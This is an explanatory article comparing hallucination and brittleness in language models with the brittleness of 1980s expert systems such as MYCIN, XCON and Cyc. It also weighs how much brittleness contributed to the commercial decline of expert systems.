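# Hallucination and brittleness in language models compared with the brittleness of expert systems

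## Expert systems, language models and the meaning of brittleness

An expert system is a computer program that answers questions in one domain, such as the treatment of blood infections, by applying rules drawn from human experts. Research groups built the first well-known ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the late 1980s there were thousands, in medicine, geology, manufacturing, finance and machine repair. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

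People build expert systems and language models in almost entirely different ways, but sceptics about language models compare the two because of a well-known fault in expert systems. Expert systems did well inside their domain but failed outside it, often without giving any sign that they had left it. Researchers called this brittleness, and some writers later blamed it for the systems' commercial decline. Sceptics see the same fault in language models, which produce falsehoods as fluently as facts and sometimes fail on a problem after solving a nearly identical one. Others reply that these errors have different causes and shrink as models improve. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about the word "brittleness", which different writers use for different failures.

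### Facts, rules and an inference engine

Lachman's tutorial for psychologists, *Expert systems* (1989), describes the usual design of these systems. A database holds facts about the current case. A knowledge base holds general knowledge about the domain, most often as production rules. A production rule is an if-then rule whose conclusion or action follows when its condition matches the facts in the database. The inference engine is the algorithm that does the matching. It finds a rule whose condition fits, adds the conclusion to the database as a new fact, and looks again, since the new fact may satisfy another rule's condition.

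The engine can use forward chaining, which starts from the facts and draws every conclusion the rules allow, or backward chaining, which starts from a question, finds the rules that could answer it, and then looks for the facts those rules need.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It worked backward from possible conclusions to the evidence for them. The physician answered about fifty questions at a terminal, and the program then printed the organisms it had found likely and a prescription. In the sample consultation in van Melle, *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the patient is a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The printout lists four possible organisms and recommends one drug, gentamicin, that covers all of them, at a dose based on body weight.

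One of MYCIN's rules, number 36, reads in plain English roughly as follows:

> If the organism is gram-negative (a group identified by a standard dye test), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

Suppose the engine's current goal is to identify an organism. It retrieves every rule that draws a conclusion about identity, including rule 36. That rule needs three facts, and each missing fact becomes a new goal that other rules may satisfy. If no rule can, the program asks the physician. If the physician doesn't know either, the engine drops the rule and tries the others.

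The rule base grew to about 500 such rules. Because each was a separate, readable unit, the program could also print the reasons for its conclusions. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it printed that rule 33 required a round organism and that this one was already known not to be round.

The engine was simple, and Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argued that the strength of such programs lay in their knowledge. Their favourite example was DENDRAL, a chemistry program that proposed structures for a given molecular formula. For C20H43N, the geometry of how atoms can connect allowed 42,867,912 candidates. Adding chemical knowledge in stages cut that to about a million, and rules for interpreting one further kind of laboratory measurement left only one. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that between 50 and 1,000 rules would bring a program to the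 level of a competent practitioner on many useful tasks, because those tasks were narrow.

### Certainty factors

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN gave each fact a certainty factor from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised the scheme in the mid-1970s, and Heckerman writes in *The Certainty Factor Model* that it became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

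In rule 36, if the laboratory is certain of all three findings, *Bacteroides* gets a certainty factor of 0.6. If the physician is only half sure that the organism grows without oxygen, the engine takes the lowest factor among the three conditions, 0.5, and multiplies it by 0.6 to get 0.3.

Now suppose a second rule, made up for this example: if the organism entered the blood from the gut, there is weakly suggestive evidence (0.4) that it is *Bacteroides*. Both rules apply, with every condition certain. For two pieces of evidence in favour, with factors *a* and *b*, the combined factor is *a* + *b*(1 − *a*):

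0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76

The first piece of evidence leaves a gap of 0.4 between the current belief and certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap. The order makes no difference (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 is also 0.76), and the total cannot exceed 1.

The 0.76 should not be read as a 76% chance, as Adams showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. The paper derives the combining formula, which is the same as 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), from ordinary probability theory by assuming that the pieces of evidence are statistically independent. The evidence in the example is not independent. Much of the gut has little oxygen, so an organism from there is more likely to grow without it, and the formula partly counts the same evidence twice.

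The independence assumption also restricts the numbers more than an expert supplying them would suspect. Adams gave the example of a disease that one person in eleven has and a first piece of evidence with strength 0.7. A second piece of favourable evidence could then have a strength of no more than about 0.04 if the probabilities were to stay consistent. Strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 would also be inconsistent with the same starting probability.

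Another problem is that the certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes belief in a hypothesis, not how probable the hypothesis is afterward. In an example from Adams, evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. Their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks first.

MYCIN did well despite this. Adams attributed its success to short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses, and argued that the same method would do worse in many other fields. The number beside a MYCIN diagnosis was therefore useful within the domain for which experts had tuned it, but it was not a general measure of how likely the program was to be right.

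### How a language model produces text

A language model gets its knowledge from training on text, not from rules that people write down. Developers start with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point in the text the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows.

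The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave the actual token. If a text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.69. The training procedure uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter would lower the penalty, then moves every parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of arithmetic, because all of these help determine which token comes next.

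A network at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. To produce a reply, the system computes a probability for each possible next token, picks a token (often with some randomness), appends it to the text, and repeats. Many current systems write out long working before the answer, or run searches and other programs along the way, but they still generate each token in the same way.

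A language model has no printable list of rules like MYCIN's 500. What it has learned about Paris is spread over a great many parameters, each of which also contributes to predictions about other things. No single parameter stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, so deleting one would not remove it. Researchers have traced how particular models carry out certain steps, but they are a long way from a full list of rules. A model will give reasons for an answer on request, but those reasons are also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer, whereas MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had used.

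Because a language model produces likely continuations of text, it can present a plausible but false statement as fact. This is usually called hallucination, though some authors prefer confabulation. For example, when a user asks for an obscure person's birthday, a specific date is a likely continuation whether or not the training text contained the right one. Further training can make "I don't know" the more probable reply, but hallucinations persist, and the mathematical explanation of why is much more involved than this outline.

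Much of the argument about whether such errors will go away concerns scale, meaning the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation that developers use to train a model. Newer models are not always trained at greater scale. Developers often release a small, cheap model after a large one, and a newer model may be better because of improved training methods, without any increase in scale.

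### McCarthy's two-part definition

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, gave the definition of brittleness that later writers on expert systems quoted. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) granted that expert systems often performed impressively in their specialties, but said they were brittle in two ways. The first is *narrow scope*: people cannot use the systems, or easily extend them, beyond the domain their designers planned for. The second is *unawareness of limits*: the systems "usually don't recognize their own limitations", and answer questions outside their domain anyway.

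McCarthy attributed both failings to a lack of common sense, the everyday knowledge that any person has. This is a hypothesis about the cause of brittleness, not part of its definition, since a different kind of system could have the same two failings for another reason.

His main example was MYCIN. He reported that when physicians used it as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising doctors, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. It had still not gone into routine use. Some of the experts he consulted would have been content for it to be sold to doctors, as long as someone kept its knowledge up to date. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments, because it could not detect its own limitations.

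Keeping MYCIN up to date was a concern. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease and the bacterium that causes it only after the program was finished. If a user entered a bacterium that was new to the program, it displayed "unrecognized response".

Such repairs were fairly easy within the domain. Van Melle stressed that MYCIN's builders could add or change individual rules without disrupting the others. Extending the system beyond its domain was harder. McCarthy pointed out that it had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were not really among the things it could reason about, so it could not compare two of them or learn from its cases.

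Production rules also represented everyday facts poorly. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy gave the example that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain why the dog is barking, but a production rule ties it to one procedure.

Douglas Lenat, who spent much of his career on Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, described how this affects the people who maintain such a program. In the talk *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he gave the example of a rule that a patient who reports a condition has it. Sooner or later a patient lies, perhaps about insanity in the family, and the program gets a diagnosis wrong. Someone then adds an exception for anything the patient might lie about. More exceptions follow, and hardly any of them are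 about medicine.

The example people remember of a program unaware of its limits is MYCIN's advice on cholera. According to McCarthy, if the user enters that the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before then. MYCIN's rules went straight from information about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what would happen next. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects of treatment, but the program contained only their conclusions. It had no way to represent the patient losing fluid while the antibiotic worked.

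The same program could fail in two different ways. With the unfamiliar bacterium, it visibly stopped, and the physician knew to look elsewhere. With cholera, it gave a wrong answer in the same form as its good ones, without any warning. Most likely, the bacterium's name was missing from the program's vocabulary and the cholera organism's name was present, so the stop is weak evidence that the program could assess its own competence. A vocabulary check catches unknown words but misses known words in situations that the rule-writers had not considered.

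Expert systems did not always give an answer, although they are popularly pictured that way. Lachman describes how a backward-chaining program that cannot establish the hypothesis it is testing reports this and ends the run. But while the programs' knowledge was explicit, they usually lacked any statement of where their rules stopped being reliable. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) made this point about a whole class of systems, with MYCIN as the example.

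How much a silent error matters depends on who reads the output. McCarthy expected a physician to know that cholera patients need treatment for the diarrhoea as well. In the discussion after the lecture, printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. He suspected that the worry came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots.

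Two other stories from the period are better known than the cholera case but weaker as evidence, because neither records an actual run. Lenat and Feigenbaum supposed that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might find measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its bodywork. In his talk, Lenat joked that MYCIN, asked to help with a broken bicycle, would name the kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely had. MYCIN controlled the dialogue, so nobody could have typed in a question about a bicycle. Both stories still illustrate how such programs do not detect when a case is outside their limits, since their rules contain nothing to establish that the patient is a living thing.

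Lenat and Feigenbaum also described an expert system as operating on a high plateau of competence until it reaches the edge of its knowledge, where it drops off a cliff. They added that people have the same problem, but their plateau is much broader and the fall is gentler. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can use general knowledge of electronics, then experience with other products from the same manufacturer, and, as a last resort, hit the device. On this view, brittleness is a matter of degree, and the fair comparison for any machine is with people's imperfect performance at the edge of their own knowledge.

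Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted McCarthy's definition but themselves described brittleness as what happens when software meets problems its builders did not foresee. McCarthy (1989), in *Expert Systems and Mathematical Logic*, repeated his definition almost word for word and added an example of what was missing. A cyclist crossing the Stanford campus might one day meet a herd of sheep. No sensible model of campus cycling would include sheep, but a person can use general knowledge of animals and people to cope, by taking another road or walking the bicycle through.

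### Sensitivity to small changes

Writers on language models often use "brittle" for something that is not in McCarthy's definition. A model may solve a word problem about the price of apples, then get it wrong when someone changes the names of the people in it, reorders the sentences, or adds a remark about the colour of the apples. This is *sensitivity to small changes*, in which a change that should not affect the answer turns a right answer into a wrong one. As far as a person can tell, the altered problem is no further outside the system's domain than the original.

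This failure had little chance to appear in expert systems. MYCIN's users answered fixed questions with single words or standard phrases. The program had a large dictionary of synonyms and corrected simple spelling mistakes. In van Melle's sample consultation, the physician types "BLOD" and the program reads it as "BLOOD". Most harmless variation in wording was therefore gone before the program applied its rules. The designers achieved this kind of robustness by letting the user say very little. A language model accepts any text, so users can put the same question in endless ways, and its developers cannot test them all.

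A system can be brittle in one of these three senses without being brittle in the others. A pocket calculator has a very narrow scope, yet it shows an error when someone divides by zero, and changing the names in a word problem doesn't affect its result. A language model can discuss cholera, bicycles and measles in one conversation, so its scope is hardly narrow, but it can still invent a reference for what it says about each. It might also learn to decline every question beyond its knowledge and still make mistakes when arithmetic problems are reworded. If new names in a word problem lower a model's score, that is evidence of sensitivity to small changes, but a separate test is needed to show whether the model can detect when a question is beyond its knowledge.

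## Establishing how far brittleness caused the decline of expert systems

By the usual estimates, companies and investors put about a billion dollars into expert systems in 1985 alone. Gill noted in *Early Expert-Systems* (1995) that forecasters had expected a $4 billion market, but it reached roughly a tenth of that. The historian Thomas Haigh shows in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the phrase "expert system" was as common in print as "artificial intelligence" at its peak, and that its use fell steeply in the 1990s.

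Brittleness is one of at least four possible causes of the decline of expert systems, though people who compare these systems with language models often assume it was responsible. Brittleness here means the two failings McCarthy described, the systems' narrow scope and their failure to detect their limits, since sensitivity to small changes hardly arose in expert systems. The rules may also have cost too much to keep up to date. The market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers on which many of the systems ran, collapsed in 1987. And companies may have dropped working programs because the people who maintained them left or the managers who had paid for them lost interest.

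*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives the usual technical account. People wrote off expert systems as a failed technology as they came to see that the systems were unreliable at the edge of their knowledge, lacked common sense, could not learn and cost a great deal to maintain. This account does not show how much each problem contributed to the decline. Establishing that requires looking at what happened to particular systems and firms.

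### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Advocates most often cited XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check orders for its VAX minicomputers. Customers chose from a long list of components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. DEC employed technical editors to catch these mistakes by hand, which delayed production, and several attempts to automate the job had failed.

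John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program for it, at first called R1. According to McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, the program took a purchase order, worked out what it had to add or substitute, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical machine fitted together. DEC's factories used it regularly from January 1980. It then grew quickly:

| Year | Rules in XCON |
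|---|---|
| 1980 | about 750 |
| 1981 | about 1,000 |
| about 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | about 6,200 |

The first three figures come from *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a DEC employee. (Haigh gives 480 rules for the first release, perhaps because he was counting an earlier version.) By 1987 about half the rules, some 3,100, changed every year, or about twelve every working day, mostly because DEC kept bringing out new products. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but its maintainers found it harder and harder to change, and DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, to rewrite the whole program in.

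DEC had not expected to need specialists to maintain XCON. According to Polit, the company handed the program to a group made up mostly of its own engineers, few of whom were experts in AI and none of whom knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take it over. When a second system arrived, to help salespeople draw up orders, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, so DEC had to train more people. The company eventually ran a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system.

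By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, a number that Haigh takes from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by members of DEC's team. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, puts the savings at $25 million a year, and Haigh reports DEC's claim of more than $40 million for XCON and a related system. If each of the 59 staff cost DEC $200,000 a year, a high figure for the 1980s, upkeep would have cost about $12 million a year. DEC had reasons to exaggerate the savings, but it would have had to overstate them at least twofold for upkeep to have cost more than the programs saved.

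DEC could therefore afford to maintain its rules, but few other companies had an application worth $40 million a year. Haigh argues that the market failed because firms bought software to automate expertise and then had to hire new experts to maintain it, at a time when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

It seems more accurate to count this as maintenance than as brittleness, though the choice is partly a matter of classification. XCON could not handle a new disk drive until somebody wrote rules for it, and McCarthy's definition of brittleness does include systems that people cannot easily extend. But he was talking about extension beyond the original domain, and DEC was mostly trying to keep up with changes within it. The human editors also had to learn about each new drive, but they could do so by reading the manual. Updating XCON took more work because it required a trained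 programmer. Someone who counts the need for these updates as narrow scope will attribute much more of the decline to brittleness.

There is little sign that XCON's inability to detect its own limits did it any harm. According to the Middlesex page, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. DEC kept using it even though, if that rate held throughout, it got between 1,600 and 4,000 orders wrong.

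### Why companies stopped using their systems

XCON might be a lucky exception. Gill's study is the best check on this because it followed up a group of early commercial systems. Gill started with a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications from the early and mid-1980s, traced a subset of them by telephone, and collected detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive.

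Gill found that the most important factors in the short lives of many expert systems appeared to be managerial, and concluded that failure to meet technical or economic objectives was not the cause. Users did not accept some systems, and companies could not keep the developers of others. Some failed in the move from development to maintenance, or were no longer needed when the organisation's priorities shifted.

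Gill's result counts strongly against the simple view that brittleness caused the decline, but brittleness could still have contributed in two ways. First, "Users did not accept it" doesn't explain why users rejected a system, and one reason could be that they had caught it giving a stupid answer. Second, a system can meet its technical objectives and still be brittle if its builders set those objectives using cases from inside the domain, as they naturally would. Gill's result therefore rules out poor performance on the intended task as the main cause, but it is weaker evidence about performance at the edges of the domain.

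*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in business use, with 97% of the papers dating from 1986 or later. People publish successes more readily than failures, and a system that was running when someone described it may have stopped a year later. Still, companies were putting expert systems to work, and writing about them, well after the trouble in the market had begun, which would be odd if firms had learned by 1987 that such programs could not be trusted.

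### Why the market did not grow

The collapse of the Lisp machine market is the cause whose timing is easiest to establish and the one least related to brittleness. Most AI research used the programming language Lisp, and Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated and Texas Instruments sold workstations designed to run it fast, with programming environments that specialists admired. But companies such as Sun and Apollo were selling general-purpose workstations to far more customers. Senator recounts that the makers of Lisp machines could not keep up and that cheaper general-purpose computers replaced their products. Either kind of computer would have run a brittle program as well as a robust one, so brittleness gave buyers little reason to switch.

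The collapse of the Lisp machine market ruined hardware firms and hurt software firms that had tied their products to the machines, but it does not explain much else. Lisp machines had never mattered much in Britain. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins's survey of British business applications supported an analyst's finding that workstations and their American software had made very little impact there. British firms mostly used personal computers to run shells, which are inference engines that the buyer fills with knowledge. American vendors also moved their shells to ordinary computers, so customers could run the same kind of software for less money. If they had badly wanted it, the lower price should have helped sales.

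Market figures from the time are only a rough guide to whether brittleness caused the decline of expert systems. In Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, from the start of 1990, trade newsletter editor Paul Harmon admitted that his yearly overview used a less than scientific method. He asked vendors about their sales, customers and staff, and talked to selected companies that used expert systems.

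Almost thirty years later, Harmon met a group of the industry's founders to discuss what had gone wrong. The transcript, Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018), shows that they disagreed about the cause. Harmon thought there had never been enough demand. Lenat, who had advised one of the tool companies, thought the tools were too difficult, and recalled customers switching off advanced features they did not understand. Edward Feigenbaum, who had founded several of the companies, blamed poor chief executives; one firm went through five. Brad Allen of Inference said that government money had given the first companies a skewed idea of their market. Inference was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping, but the buyers were early adopters, who then decided that the software was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

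None of the two dozen headings in that discussion concerns wrong answers. This is only moderate evidence against brittleness as a cause of the decline, because the founders had sold tools, and the people who ran the finished systems would have seen more of the systems' mistakes. Participants repeatedly raised the difficulty of getting knowledge into the programs. Feigenbaum had once asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take back to America about expert systems, and was told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

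Narrow scope does seem to have mattered commercially. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also started in research laboratories, won Turing Awards (the highest prize in computer science) and reached the market through firms close to universities. Databases made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. A database customer usually has the data already and needs a program to store and search it. The buyer of an expert system shell had to produce the knowledge, which was most of the work, and one customer's knowledge of insurance was of no use to another who repaired turbines. Feigenbaum himself said the companies had been selling reasoning and not answers. The companies that lasted longer tended to pick one application and stay with it. Inference, for example, moved into customer relations software and went public.

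Some of the technology survived under other names. Harmon described former expert system vendors who sold "business rules" software to banks and government agencies. These customers already had the rules in manuals, so nobody needed to interview an expert. By his account, Wells Fargo had 300 people working on rules at one point. The inference engines were much the same as before, so they presumably still couldn't handle cases the rules didn't cover.

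### Two attempts at a cure

Some researchers did think that brittleness was the central problem, and in the mid-1980s they proposed two very different remedies.

Lenat's project was Cyc, a hand-written store of common sense. The plan was for staff to keep adding to it until it contained enough for the program to learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated that the initial work would take about 2,000 person-years. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that American companies formed in response to competition from Japan, funded the project. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million, starting in 1983, but totals of that size may well be for MCC as a whole. If 400 people had worked on Cyc from 1983 until it left MCC in 1994, they would have put in about 4,400 person-years, more than twice Lenat's estimate, without getting the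 program to the point where it could learn the rest by reading.

A private company took over Cyc that year and has continued to develop and license it. Cyc now contains some 30 million rules, almost 5,000 times as many as XCON had in 1987. Haigh concludes that Lenat's grand vision did not materialise, partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build, and that Cyc mostly showed the limits of the approach. Lenat and Gary Marcus later proposed combining Cyc with language models.

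Cyc came too late to have helped or hurt the expert systems market of the 1980s, though it is often cited as proof that brittleness was incurable. It does suggest that the remedy for narrow scope ran into the same obstacle as the business, because people had to write the knowledge down and this took far too long. McCarthy could still have been right that the programs lacked common sense.

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted the program to find its own rules. His 1986 paper *Escaping Brittleness* described a classifier system, which begins with a population of simple if-then rules, which may be random, and gives each rule a number called its strength. When several rules match the situation, they bid to act, and stronger rules can bid more. The system subtracts the winning rule's bid from its strength and adds it to the strength of the rules that acted just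 before and set up its opportunity. If the action earns a reward, the system adds the reward to the strength of the rule that took it.

Suppose a rule has a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it. It gives 10 to its predecessor, receives a reward of 30, and ends with 120. Next time it bids 12, so its predecessor receives 12 instead of 10. Over many rounds, credit passes back along the chain to rules that receive no direct reward but make later success possible. At intervals, a genetic algorithm, a procedure loosely modelled on breeding, combines parts of strong rules into new ones, which replace weak ones.

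In principle, Holland's scheme deals with both upkeep and narrow scope. If DEC's products changed, rules that no longer brought reward would lose strength and others would take over, without a programmer rewriting half of them every year. Rules could also ignore some features of a situation, so a very general rule could serve as a fallback when nothing more specific applied. But a fallback produces a response in an unfamiliar case without any warning that the case is unfamiliar. The scheme had no obvious remedy for a system's unawareness of its limits, and might even have made that problem worse.

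Classifier systems became a small research field and never displaced hand-written rules in business. Learning eventually prevailed through neural networks, which adjust their parameters differently from classifier systems. Holland was right to favor learning, at least on upkeep.

### Comparisons with the present boom

Writers who compare the two booms mostly focus on their economics. *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018), published before language models were widely known, held that the experience of the expert systems community had foreshadowed much of the enthusiasm for machine learning. Senator's paper tries directly to draw lessons from the first boom for the second, and deliberately sets aside whether developers will solve hallucination.

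Senator finds the same excessive excitement and reliance on special hardware in both periods, but the differences are large. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, compared with about $1 billion in 1985. Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mostly to research laboratories, while the chips for language models come from some of the richest companies in the world and fit into ordinary computing infrastructure. Senator describes three ways a boom can end: disillusionment, as happened with expert systems; a slow settling into realistic uses; or "explosion", in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet eventually did. Senator does not rule out the third for language models.

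Haigh is more hostile to the new technology. His later column in Communications of the ACM, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, calls language models "engines of bullshit", a judgement based partly on his own tests of a version of ChatGPT that is now well out of date. Yet the differences he tabulates between the two periods make it harder to predict a second collapse from the first. The older AI was mostly academic, relied on government money and seldom left the laboratory, whereas the newer kind is mostly commercial, relies on investors' money and is widely used on the big technology companies' platforms. The table also contrasts hand-written rules with training on data.

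If expert systems declined in the 1980s mainly because their rules were expensive to write and revise, their fate is a poor guide to that of language models, which acquire knowledge in another way. Language models' errors could still be as bad as the sceptics say, but the history of expert systems would give no independent reason to expect a commercial decline.

### How much of the decline brittleness explains

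How much brittleness contributed depends on which decline is meant. It explains almost none of the collapse of the Lisp machine market, which cheaper computers are enough to explain. It probably explains only a small part of why companies abandoned particular expert systems. Gill's survey is the strongest evidence for this, and XCON fits the same pattern, since it performed satisfactorily but had thousands of rule changes a year.

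Brittleness explains more of why the market stayed small. Because each system covered one narrow domain, each new customer needed another expensive round of knowledge-gathering, which held back sales of tools even when the finished programs worked well. Upkeep and poor management contributed at least as much. Brittleness probably mattered even more among researchers, because they had hoped for a route to general intelligence and Cyc failed to provide one, but the evidence for this is largely their own later accounts.

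Almost all of this concerns narrow scope. Unawareness of limits, the failing that most resembles hallucination, is by far the least likely to have caused the commercial decline. Its best-known example, the cholera case, comes from MYCIN, which never went into routine use. But some experts wanted to keep MYCIN out of practice because of this failing. Gill's survey, which drew on a catalogue of commercial applications, could not have counted a program that stayed in the laboratory for this reason. Unawareness of limits may therefore have contributed more to keeping expert systems out of medicine than to their commercial decline.

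## Turning the sceptics' comparison into testable claims

The most direct comparison with expert systems is in Brachman and Levesque's *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021). It defines brittleness as a failure to produce reasonable results, or in many cases any results, just beyond the boundaries of a system's expertise. Brachman and Levesque called this a well-known shortcoming of the expert systems of the 1980s and wrote that it "applies equally well" to systems trained on large amounts of data. Like McCarthy, they blamed a lack of common sense. Their definition is wider than his, which concerned a program being unaware of its limits, because it also covers a program that stops, as MYCIN did at an unfamiliar bacterium.

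In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called expert systems brittle because they often could not generalise or adapt to new situations. Mitchell wrote that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could also produce unpredictable errors in unfamiliar situations, "like all AI systems of the past". The suggested cause was shortcut learning, in which a network learns associations in its training data that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Mitchell's later essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, gives an example from 2018. A network that classified skin lesions was more likely to call one malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers had often appeared in the training pictures of malignant lesions.

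In that June 2026 essay, Mitchell granted that AI systems could converse on seemingly any topic, write complex code and help solve long-standing problems in mathematics. The complaint was now that their abilities were jagged, meaning that a model can answer a question perfectly and then struggle when someone words it differently. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". The remark carries some weight because Sutskever runs an AI company and is hardly hostile to the technology. But Sutskever is comparing the models with people, not with expert systems.

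Lenat had quoted McCarthy's definition of brittleness in 1985 but was using the word differently by 2023. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, lists three faults of language models. They are untrustworthy, since ChatGPT had supported an answer to a physician with a convincing reference to an article that did not exist. They are unstable, since their behaviour can change from one month to the next. And they are brittle, since they make mistakes that no person would make. ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. The paper therefore treats an invented reference as a failure of trustworthiness and not as brittleness, although it is the error most like MYCIN's advice on cholera.

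These writers agree more about the symptoms than about the future. Brachman and Levesque called for a new science of common sense and did not forecast a stall. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University on jagged intelligence ("it works when it works"). Kambhampati recommends pairing the models with programs that check their output. Mitchell thought in 2021 that the cycle of AI booms and "winters" would probably continue, but in the 2026 essay makes no such forecast and mainly questions other people's predictions of success.

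Marcus predicts that progress will stall. He published an essay titled "Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall" in 2022. In Hoffmann's interview *Not on the Best Path*, from soon after the 2024 Nobel Prizes, he said that adding data was not solving the core problems and that the big companies were disappointed with their training runs. The economist Gary Smith argues in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* that scaling will not produce artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches people at cognitive tasks generally. This is a weaker claim, because models could improve for a long time without reaching that point.

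Sceptics also cite the first-step fallacy, a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the mistake of treating every improvement in a program as progress towards true AI. Mitchell repeats an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Marcus made much the same point in The New Yorker in 2012, calling deep learning a better ladder that would not necessarily get anyone to the moon. This is a fair warning against reading too much into early success, but it doesn't imply that progress will stall, since programs could keep improving for years without reaching true AI.

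### Marcus's experiment with even and odd numbers

Marcus's technical case is older than today's language models. For *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he trained small neural networks to copy a string of ten binary digits from input to output. A network trained on all 1,024 such strings mastered the task. Marcus then trained a network on only the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. Given 1111111111, an odd number, it returned 1111111110. Changing the number of units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference. By contrast, adults who saw a five-digit version of the problem consistently copied the last digit.

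The failure follows from the way the training procedure adjusts the network. Each connection between two units has a weight, and after each example that weight changes by

learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit.

The input unit for the last digit was always 0 during training, so every change to its connections was some number multiplied by 0, and those connections kept their random starting weights.

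A separate problem on the output side is that each unit's error signal ignores the other output units. For a unit with target *t* and actual output *y*, the signal is (*t* − *y*) × *y* × (1 − *y*), which has no term for the others. Suppose the ninth unit should give 1 and gives 0.6. Its error signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096, and training raises the weights of its active connections. The tenth unit's target is always 0, so if it also gives 0.6, its signal is −0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144, and training lowers the weights of its own active connections. The tenth unit therefore learns only to stay at 0, however well the other nine learn to copy.

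This let Marcus define the boundary of the "training space" exactly. An input lies outside it if it contains a feature value that never occurred in training, such as a 1 in the last binary place. An unseen even number is still inside, and networks can often handle such cases. Training on more even numbers would not help with odd ones, and neither did training on another task. Marcus first trained a network to copy all ten digits, then to reverse strings using only even numbers, and it still could not reverse the odd ones.

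Marcus also conceded that the network's answer was a perfectly reasonable induction, since no output in training ended in 1. The answer was a failure only when compared with how people respond.

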